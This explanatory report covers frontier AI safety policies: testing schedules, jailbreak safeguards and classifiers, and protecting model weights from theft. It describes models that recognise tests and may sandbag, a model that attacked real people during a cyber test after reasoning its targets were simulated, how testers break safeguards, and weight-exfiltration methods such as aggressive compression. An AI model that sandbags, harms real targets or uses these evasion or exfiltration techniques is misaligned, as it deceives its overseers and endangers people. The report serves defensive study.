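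The three-month rule was meant to catch gradual improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic later estimated informally that improvements after pretraining were worth a factor of three a year, or about 1.3 in three months. A model at 0.67D would reach at most about 0.88D by the next test, still below the danger level, D. The rule could not help with a sudden advance or a stolen copy. At the same yearly rate, a thief would raise a stolen model from 0.67D to D, a factor of 1.5, in about four and a half months.

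In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It said the three-month schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. By Anthropic's estimate, models would improve by a factor of about 1.7 in six months, so the old buffer would have been too small, because a model just below the alarm could have reached 1.15D before the next test.

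Anthropic dropped the fixed sixfold buffer mainly because the science of testing was too immature to predict how large the buffer should be. To set a warning level at one-sixth of the compute at which a model would reach the threshold, a developer has to know that amount of compute, although nobody has yet seen a model at that level. The developer also has to know what test score a model with one-sixth of that compute would get. If an ability appears suddenly during training, a low score beforehand gives little warning. The 2024 policy instead asked testers for informal forecasts of how much the results would improve before the next round of testing.

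The change was more honest about the uncertainty, but outsiders lost a figure they could use to check the company's decisions. Google still uses a safety buffer but doesn't state its size. It sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag a model before it can reach a Critical Capability Level between assessments. If a model sets off an alert but still seems far from the critical level, Google may move the alert threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy also allowed the company to replace an overcautious test, but only after pausing training and updating the published policy.

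### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

A single convincing success can show that a model has an ability, but a failure is much harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the prompt may have been poor, or the software around the model may have broken. Even when the prompt and software work properly, a model that fails 30 independent attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of nearly 10%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. That rate would be enough for an attacker who can try hundreds of times.

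Under its first policy, Anthropic mostly treated a model as having reached a threshold only once it passed a test. The 2024 version reversed the burden of proof, requiring the company to show that a model was far enough below a threshold or else act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic expected that there might be a long period when it could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

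Some developers therefore add safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 for this reason in May 2025, and OpenAI later used similar reasoning when it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. This approach lets a developer act before there is proof of danger, which might come only after the damage, but it may also restrict a harmless model and block its customers' requests.

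The rule also doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. In their *System Card* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the model can meaningfully help people with basic training make a known weapon. The company judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to design a new one. Three weeks later, it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, because that model still had several of the weaknesses that had supported that conclusion about Mythos 5.1.

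Specific weaknesses are better evidence that a model is below a threshold than a low average score, because an expert can explain why those weaknesses would stop a project. But they are weaknesses of the model as Anthropic tested it, and a well-funded team might work around them, for instance by having people do the steps the model fails at.

### Saturated and contaminated tests

A benchmark, or standard set of test questions, is saturated when new models answer nearly all of it correctly. It can then no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one, or quickly rule out danger, since no new model fails it. But a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* points out that benchmarks do not show whether novices can get expert-level help from a model or apply it during long, complicated work. As benchmarks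 saturate, developers therefore turn to trials with people and expert judgement, which are slower and harder to repeat.

Contamination occurs when a model has trained on the questions used to test it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares this to having seen the test answers beforehand. Contamination inflates scores in ordinary product comparisons, and in tests for dangerous abilities it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. This causes problems, even though it may seem a safe mistake, because it gives the developer a plausible excuse to dismiss a high score and makes it harder to tell how quickly the real ability is growing.

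### Models that suspect a test

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, or at least consider the possibility. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2026, is based on the institute's tests of models before release. In 96% of runs of one of these tests, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

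A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and neither the thought nor the belief necessarily changes what the model does. At this rate, however, testers can't use the simplest check, which is to compare how the model behaves when it suspects a test with how it behaves when it doesn't. In 100 runs, they would have only about four without the suspicion, far too few for a useful comparison.

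Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of a test influenced a decision. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the behavioural audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored high enough to indicate such a link, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The audits and the UK test measured different things, so the 43% and the 96% are not comparable. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

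A model might behave better during a test because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the UK incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real people during a cyber test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

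A model that recognizes a capability test may sandbag, meaning it deliberately underperforms, which makes a low score less reliable. A high score is still good evidence that the model has the ability, because it cannot fake a successful break-in to a well-built test network. Test awareness therefore mainly makes it harder to rule out a danger, which was already harder than confirming one.

Fine-tuning a model to succeed at the tested task may reveal some of the hidden ability, but testers cannot be sure that it reveals all of it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related limitations of its case that the risk from misaligned models is low: the models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, and they may be aware of tests more often than it believes. The UK result provides no evidence that Mythos 5.2 held back on capability tests, but its low scores now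 need more support from other evidence than earlier models' low scores did.

### Testing during training and before internal use

A developer that restricts only release can finish a model, test it and withhold it if necessary. To restrict training, the developer needs test results while the model is still being trained. These are harder to get because a half-trained model may not follow instructions or use tools well, and its abilities may not improve steadily as training continues.

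In 2023 Anthropic planned to fine-tune unfinished models before testing them, and to adjust the difficulty of the tasks to account for what those models could not yet do. If a test showed that a model had passed the threshold for the next safety level before the required security was in place, the company would immediately lock down the model's weights. Its chief executive, head of security and others would then meet to decide whether to delete the weights.

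By 2024 Anthropic had a simpler method for models that resembled one it had already tested. Once it found that a model needed ASL-3 security, it would compare every later model with that one during pretraining. If a later model matched the earlier one in effective compute and the security was not ready, Anthropic would stop training. This method required no tests on dangerous tasks, but it could not identify the first model to reach a threshold. If a model was just below a threshold, Anthropic could require the next full assessment before the usual fourfold increase in effective compute.

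Google requires its full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model externally, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It also compares versions of a model after each completed round of post-training to see whether their abilities have changed enough to matter. Google requires safeguards against misuse for weapons and cyberattacks only for external release, but it requires safeguards for AI research and misalignment for high-risk internal use as well. It therefore needs to test for those abilities before staff start using the model that way.

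OpenAI's Critical level creates a similar need, because it already applies during development. Other developers are less specific. METR's review, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covered twelve policies. It found that nine had provisions on when or how often to test, and only seven had provisions on fully drawing out a model's abilities.

A model can be in use inside a company, and at risk of theft, for weeks or months before customers see it. METR published its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but they date from 23 September. Anthropic's August risk report discusses both released and unreleased models, and describes a review before internal deployment.

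## Safeguards against misuse of a released model

No single safeguard reliably keeps customers from using a released model's dangerous abilities, so developers combine several: model refusals, classifiers that screen requests and answers, account monitoring, bans, and quick fixes when someone finds a jailbreak.

### Trained refusals

Refusals are trained into the model, so they add almost nothing to the cost of running it. They work much better against open requests for forbidden content than against disguised ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried thousands of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons on a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model that had only its trained refusals, and it resisted 14% of them. This was a harsh test, because the researchers, who work at Anthropic, had already discarded every attempt that failed on a model with no refusal training.

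A developer can train a model to refuse more often, but it will then refuse more harmless questions from students, doctors and chemists. The model can also usually access only the current conversation, so if a customer splits a harmful project across thirty conversations, each may look harmless.

More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack and finds almost no correlation (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes strong defences mostly to the effort and money a developer spends on them.

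### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier is a program, often a smaller language model, that scores how likely text is to be harmful. If the score is too high, the service blocks the request or cuts off the answer. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers because the researchers start from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. For example, the rules on chemical weapons permit explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals.

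Sharma and colleagues used one classifier to check the request and another to check the answer. The second updated its score after every token, so it could stop an answer partway through. To create training data, a model without refusals wrote sample questions and answers, both allowed and prohibited. The researchers used software to translate, reword and disguise these samples, then trained the classifiers on them.

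Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak for a prototype guarded model. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total trying. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the best participant got answers to six questions across all attempts combined.

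Six out of ten may sound alarming, but a weapons project can fail at a single missing step. Suppose a project has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each:

0.6^10 ≈ 0.006

The attacker would get all ten answers about 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that the classifiers could greatly reduce the help an attacker gets with a long process. Their calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't retry, so it probably overstates how well the safeguards work.

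The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. The researchers built a second version for chemical weapons. It stopped more than 95% of the jailbreak attempts in their automated test, raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. But people had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, not this second version, so the study did not show that one system could be both hard to break and practical to use.

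Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They found that the older design could miss harmful material that was recognisable only when the question and answer were read together, so they built an "exchange classifier" that reads both. This was harder to fool but took 50% more compute, and they looked for a check that needed little compute to run first.

The researchers chose a linear probe. As a model processes each token, it calculates a long list of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each of these by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a harm score. Because the model has to calculate the activations anyway, the probe adds little computation. In their example, it takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

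In the final system, the probe checks everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The service then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

This works better than combining two ordinary classifiers because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The next table compares the systems. An attack counts as serious if it got at least half as much detail as a model without safeguards gives on more than five of eight weapons questions.

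| System | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Attacks per million attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

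If the older classifiers still added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model, the final system would add less than 1%.

The improvement in robustness is less certain. At the older design's rate, the testers would have expected to find 3.7 serious attacks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the final system in roughly 1,700 hours. They also found none for the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

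At a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000, a hypothetical service that handled 100 million exchanges a day would refuse 50,000 of them. Most of those would probably come from innocent people, because serious attackers are rare. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased wrongful refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

Even a successful jailbreak can make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, and its score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two scores suggests that an attacker might find another jailbreak that lowers the score less.

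### Monitoring, bans and repairs

Developers also look for patterns across an account's whole history, which can reveal a project that someone has spread over many harmless-looking requests. OpenAI's list of possible safeguards includes human investigators, contacts with law enforcement and programs that scan overall usage. Because this monitoring works partly after the fact, it blocks fewer legitimate requests, but some harmful answers will already have gone out. That may be acceptable for a weapons project that takes months, but monitoring is less useful against a cyberattack that an AI agent can finish in an afternoon.

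Monitoring takes staff time and reduces users' privacy, since the developer has to keep conversations and let people read some of them. It takes more computing power when the developer also monitors the model's own activity. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring of this kind for its most capable models adds about 20% to computing costs and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes.

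When monitoring finds a malicious user, the developer can close the account. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who circumvent its safeguards may lose access. A ban has little effect if the person can open a new account the same day, so OpenAI suggests having testers try to create accounts undetected. Wrongly banning a customer is also more serious than wrongly blocking one answer, because the customer loses the whole service.

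Resellers make bans harder to enforce, because thousands of people may be using the model through one company's account. Since 20 November 2026, companies have needed OpenAI's approval to pass on direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). An app that uses a model only for its own features doesn't need approval.

Repairs deal with the jailbreak itself, for instance by retraining a classifier to recognise it. OpenAI treats the time it takes to patch a new jailbreak as evidence of how well its safeguards work. A repair may still leave similar attacks open. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the attacks that AISI reported, but AISI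 expected further testing to find more like them.

Repairs can also take longer than a developer would like. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the restrictions had been lifted. Those eighteen days may include time the government took to decide to lift them, as well as time spent on the repair.

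### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so it measures how much expert work is needed to break each system. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological misuse. Experts broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, but the later one took them more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, roughly 40 times as much work. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

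Biology is one of the best-defended subjects, though. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher from the institute describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. In some cases AISI didn't need a jailbreak, because the model answered the malicious request.

Similar tests have since covered safeguards against hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. Because the models and tasks differed, the similar times for hacking (six hours) and biology (seven) don't show that the two areas are equally well protected.

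The hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak are also becoming a less reliable measure of a safeguard's strength. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a program can find jailbreaks, the cost of running it may matter more than an expert's time.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, an amount that would deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded group. It did break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the costs for the four models differed more than a hundredfold. An attacker who can choose between services will use the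 least protected one that is capable enough, so one company's safeguards help only until a competitor with weaker safeguards offers a similarly capable model.

Another kind of test counts how many harmful requests get through, whether or not a single jailbreak works on all of them. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), researchers at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran hundreds of thousands of automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The attacks covered 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories, and an attack counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. All three models resisted most attacks. An earlier version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), reports that disguising requests in a fixed way almost never worked and that most successes came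 from attacks that adapted after each failure. Monitoring should help against these adaptive attacks because they leave a record of failed attempts.

### Different access for different users

Some people have good reasons to use abilities that a developer withholds from the public. A virologist may need detailed help with a pathogen, and a security engineer may need a working attack to prove a flaw is real. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists user verification, tiered access and staged release among the ways to limit who can use which abilities.

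OpenAI calls its version of this "trust-based access". The developer has to argue that the people it admits will not use the model to cause severe harm. It can support the argument with established customer relationships, identity checks and measures to keep banned users from returning. Trusted users may also get different usage limits or fine-tuning permissions. OpenAI suggests widening access gradually while watching for abuse.

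Anthropic said in its May 2025 policy that it would consider tiered access for models with advanced hacking abilities. A year later it used this approach, releasing Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and giving trusted organisations Claude Mythos, the version without them. In biology, one proposal mentioned earlier would keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users could reach.

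Tiered access partly answers the complaint that safeguards hinder defenders. A classifier can judge a request only by its text, and a request to find a flaw in a web server looks much the same whether it comes from the server's owner or an attacker. AISI notes that subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to protect without blocking useful work, which helps explain why safeguards are stronger for biology than for hacking.

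Suppose a service receives a million requests about hacking, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter stops 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly stops 5% of the rest. These figures and the ones that follow are invented.

Malicious requests that get through: 1,000 × 0.05 = 50

Legitimate requests refused: 999,000 × 0.05 = 49,950

About 98% of the refused requests are legitimate. Suppose the developer exempts vetted users from the filter, and these users send 80% of the legitimate requests and, because vetting is imperfect, 2% of the malicious ones.

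Malicious requests that get through: 20 + 980 × 0.05 = 69

Legitimate requests refused: 199,800 × 0.05 = 9,990

With vetting, defenders face four-fifths fewer refusals, but 19 more malicious requests get through. Whether vetting is worthwhile depends on how much harm each of those requests could do. The 20 from vetted accounts are probably the most harmful, because those users face no filter and can work on a long project without interruption. A hacker could also take over a vetted account, so a developer has reason to monitor these accounts more closely than ordinary ones.

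Vetting also excludes some people, and a volunteer who maintains important free software may find it harder to qualify than a bank. Withholding an ability also achieves less once another company sells it. GPT-5.5 was already on public sale when it matched Mythos in AISI's tests, which led The Decoder to suggest that Anthropic's restrictions might have been unnecessary. However, GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards, although AISI got past them in six hours.

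### How good the safeguards have to be

No safeguards stop all misuse, so each developer needs a standard for deciding when its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google requires a safety case for models at its critical levels. Anthropic's May 2025 policy required protection that was "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. In its current policy, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong for known chemical and biological weapons, and recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that the risk is low.

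OpenAI used to judge safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the protected model, and now calls that approach flawed. A model that refuses every test question scores zero, but the score doesn't show what happens once somebody finds a jailbreak. OpenAI now asks for evidence about each safeguard separately.

We can compare the three standards using a hypothetical model that can help novices make a known biological weapon. Testers attack it for 2,000 hours and find one universal jailbreak, after 60 hours of work. Engineers fix the vulnerability in four days. In a separate exercise, monitors catch 18 of 20 test accounts within two days.

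At OpenAI, staff would list the ways someone could cause severe harm with the model and match each to a safeguard. The 60 hours would support a claim that the model is hard to jailbreak, and the 18 accounts would support a claim that monitors catch people who do jailbreak it. If the list also included theft of a vetted customer's account, neither figure would fully cover that threat, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could ask for more evidence. The group would then judge whether the remaining risk was small enough and make a recommendation to the company's leaders.

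Google could use the same figures, but its safety case would have to connect them to a conclusion about harm. If 50 people a year obtained a jailbreak and monitors missed 10% of them, five would keep their access. Google would have to explain why those five were unlikely to build a weapon, perhaps because the practical work is too difficult or because engineers would fix the jailbreak first.

To meet Anthropic's recommended standard, a developer would probably need much the same reasoning, plus answers to obvious objections, such as that AISI's experts might break the system in seven hours, however long the paid testers took. The developer would also have to address theft of the weights, which none of these figures cover.

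The three standards therefore call for similar evidence and differ mainly in how explicitly the developer must reason from it to a level of risk. None of them establishes whether 60 hours is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises this gap, though it approves of the kinds of misuse safeguards on OpenAI's list.

Safety standards can delay a release even when they are vague. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI has delayed models such as GPT-6.1 Astra until it could meet its own safety standards. OpenAI also says that outside parties test the safeguards against misuse on its most capable models.

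AISI suggests that good safeguards on the most capable models can delay the moment when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving governments and companies time to prepare. This is a more modest goal than preventing misuse altogether. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, as AISI earlier estimated, a developer could ask how much misuse its safeguards would prevent in those months, and whether that is enough time to repair vulnerable software or prepare for an outbreak.

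## Protecting model weights from theft

None of the safeguards against misuse restrain a thief who has the weights, so the developer has to prevent the theft.

### RAND's attackers and Security Levels

The usual scale for this protection comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for which the US research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and had experts score from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for each class. A Security Level (SL) is the protection a developer needs against one class of attacker.

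Some of the 38 routes are ordinary, such as attacking outdated software or tricking an employee out of a password. Others include bribing staff, getting a spy hired, tampering with equipment before delivery, reading the signals that leak from a machine's electronics, and armed break-in. RAND found evidence that attackers have used the vast majority of the routes. Probably only state-backed groups could use eight of the 38, so a company that worries only about criminals may never have considered those eight.

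| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access controls, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
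| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a strong attacker will probably know of flaws that the defender doesn't know about.

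RAND's SL4 and SL5 differ partly in how much a state wants the weights. SL4 attackers include countries that can run attacks at that level more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as priorities.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND therefore offers its lists of measures as a starting point, not as a certification standard. A company could implement every item at SL4 and still lose its weights through a route nobody had thought of.

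### How long SL4 and SL5 would take

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, and thought no off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published a first draft of what a developer would have to build, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The group wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

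One proposal is meant to defend against an attacker comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. It would put all work on the most dangerous models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit in "weight enclaves" within that network, each in a single building and running only software that the developer has tested and signed. Any transfer too large for an enclave's outgoing limit would have to travel on an encrypted drive. That requirement could rule out training one model across several distant data centres, because they would have to exchange large amounts of data constantly.

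Much of the time goes into buildings and chips. The draft bases its facilities on US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, and some of the AI chip security features it requires take manufacturers years to develop. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

The main drawback these sources discuss is lost productivity. Researchers would work in rooms without phones, wait for approval of their code and do without outside network services. RAND's experts disagreed most about such measures and gave very different estimates of their costs and benefits. A model on an isolated network also can't serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues accept this limitation because they designed SL5 mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research and would earn more from using the model internally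 than from selling access.

IFP, a US think tank, also thought in 2025 that security against hostile states was still years away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same timescale for securing hardware supply chains and facilities. A developer that waits to start work on SL5 until a test shows that a model needs it will therefore start too late.

### How the main defences work

A developer first has to find every copy of the weights. Developers save versions of the model at intervals during training, researchers take copies for experiments, and a public service runs the model on many machines. Strong security on the main store doesn't protect a forgotten copy on a test server, so RAND recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems.

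The developer reduces the number of people who can read the model weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted on no more than a few dozen, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A hardened interface makes the cut easier because it lets researchers query the model or start a fine-tuning run but has no command for copying the weights. Engineers keep the interface's code short and use little outside code so that they can check all of it.

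For any work that still needs direct access to the weights, one person makes a request and another must approve it. Suppose each of 100 employees has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being willing to steal the weights. There is about a 10% chance that at least one is willing, but only about a 0.5% chance that at least two are, and those two would still have to find each other. A hacker would also have to take over two accounts. The rule fails if the second person approves requests without reading them.

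Encryption makes a stolen drive useless to anyone without the key. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, and somebody who controls the machine could read them at that moment. Confidential computing addresses this in three steps:

1. The chip sends the system that holds the key a signed statement of which software it is running.
2. The system checks the statement and releases the key only if the software is the approved version.
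3. The chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area of memory that the machine's operating system and administrators can't read.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next big step, but it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. For example, some of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and chipmakers don't promise security against physical attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes special hardware to protect weights where today's secure chips don't give enough protection, such as in sensitive national security work.

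Insider monitoring covers the people who still have access to the weights. The developer logs every use of the weights, uses software to look for unusual patterns, and plants decoys that no honest employee would access. The same records can expose an outsider who is using an employee's account. Under the SL5 draft, staff with more access face stricter checks. The strictest include interviews with their references and restrictions that continue after they leave.

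### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are far larger than most data that hackers steal, so a developer can also protect them by limiting how much data leaves the data center. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that a strict enough limit could protect the weights even if an attacker had complete control of the servers.

Suppose a model has 1 trillion weights at one byte each and the thief can send out 1 megabyte per second:

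1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

That would give the security team more than a week to notice, but a thief can compress the file first. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary compression has to leave a model that still runs quickly, while a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. Their method sorts small groups of weights into clusters and stores only each group's cluster number. It then compresses the remaining errors in the same way. The thief later rebuilds approximate weights and fine-tunes the model to recover what it lost.

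This method shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, and the model lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a general knowledge test. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. Brown and colleagues estimate that weights can be compressed 16 to 100 times, starting from 16 bits per weight. For the one-byte weights in the example, the range is 8 to 50 times.

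The last column below uses another part of their model, a fixed chance of detection each day. The 5% is invented.

| Version of the model | Size | Time at 1 MB per second | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1,000 GB | 11.6 days | 55% |
| Compressed 16 times from 16 bits | 125 GB | 35 hours | 93% |
| Compressed 100 times from 16 bits | 20 GB | 5.6 hours | 99% |

The evidence for the highest ratios is weaker. Brown and colleagues measured how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model matched the originals, and inferred that even 160-fold compression might work. Still, a developer that bases its limit on the size of the uncompressed file will overestimate how long it has to stop a theft.

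The company also has to send data out of the building to serve customers. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A limit of 1 megabyte per second on outgoing data would be enough for about 3 million such users. A service with 100 million would send out 3 terabytes a day, three times the size of the model. A thief could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers sent to fake accounts.

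*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) makes it harder for a thief to hide stolen weights in a model's answers. It describes a way to check whether the model really produced each answer. A model picks its words partly at random, but the random numbers come from a known starting value, or seed, so a separate, trusted server can repeat the calculation and look for words that the model should not have picked. Because results differ slightly between chips, the thief can still hide some data. In a test on an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, less than 0.5% of the outgoing information could carry hidden data. With that limit, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a busy service would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

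Compression would bring that down again, from 200 days to 25 at the lower ratio in the table. That is still a long time to go unnoticed, but too short for the model to become obsolete.

Developers can also use compression to make weights harder to steal. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that text generally compresses much better than weights do, so a service could send compressed answers and set a tighter limit on outgoing data. It also suggests keeping the strongest model behind a weaker one, which would write the full answer with only a few bits of guidance from the stronger model.

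RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were incredibly useful and nearly painless, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to customers. Later research supports a middle position. The limits slow a thief who has to use the network, if the developer accounts for compression and checks what leaves. They don't stop an insider who copies the weights onto a drive, so they depend on the other defences to prevent that.

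### What security each threshold calls for

| Developer | Weapons | Hacking | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SL2+ | SL2+ | SL3 for substantial acceleration, SL4 for full automation |
| Anthropic, own plan | ASL-3 security or better | No threshold | Ambitious research projects on security |
| Anthropic, advice to the industry | Precautions against opportunistic theft for known weapons, roughly SL4 for new ones | No threshold | Roughly SL4 |
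| OpenAI | "High" security standard | "High" security standard | "High" security standard |

Google uses RAND's security levels as goals and chooses its own measures to meet them. Its 2026 baseline, SL2+, starts from SL2 and might add background checks, teams that look for insider threats, and tests by hackers who imitate a well-funded attacker. SL2+ does not aim to stop attacks by states.

For models that could help people build weapons, Google reasons that those who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it. This is true but incomplete, because they could also get the weights from a more skilled thief who published them. For models that could help with hacking, Google accepts that states might want the model, but expects automated defences to limit the damage and thinks stronger security would slow innovation too much. It asks for stronger security for models that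 could help with AI research, because a thief with enough chips could use the stolen model to build much more dangerous ones.

These levels are recommendations, and Google can accept lower ones. It may judge its security adequate if it matches other companies' security for similar models, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google reasons that extra protection achieves little when a rival's equally capable model is easy to steal. But if every developer reasoned this way, they would all adopt the standard of the least careful one.

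Anthropic says its ASL-3 protections include more than 100 security controls, such as preliminary limits on outgoing data. ASL-3 security is narrower than RAND's SL3, which covers insiders, because Anthropic excluded "sophisticated" insiders from ASL-3 in 2025.

For its higher thresholds, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4, but it does not promise to reach that level alone. Its own plan for automated research is to fund "moonshot" projects on unusual ways to stop the best-resourced attackers. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company had chosen and begun two of these projects by 2 April 2026.

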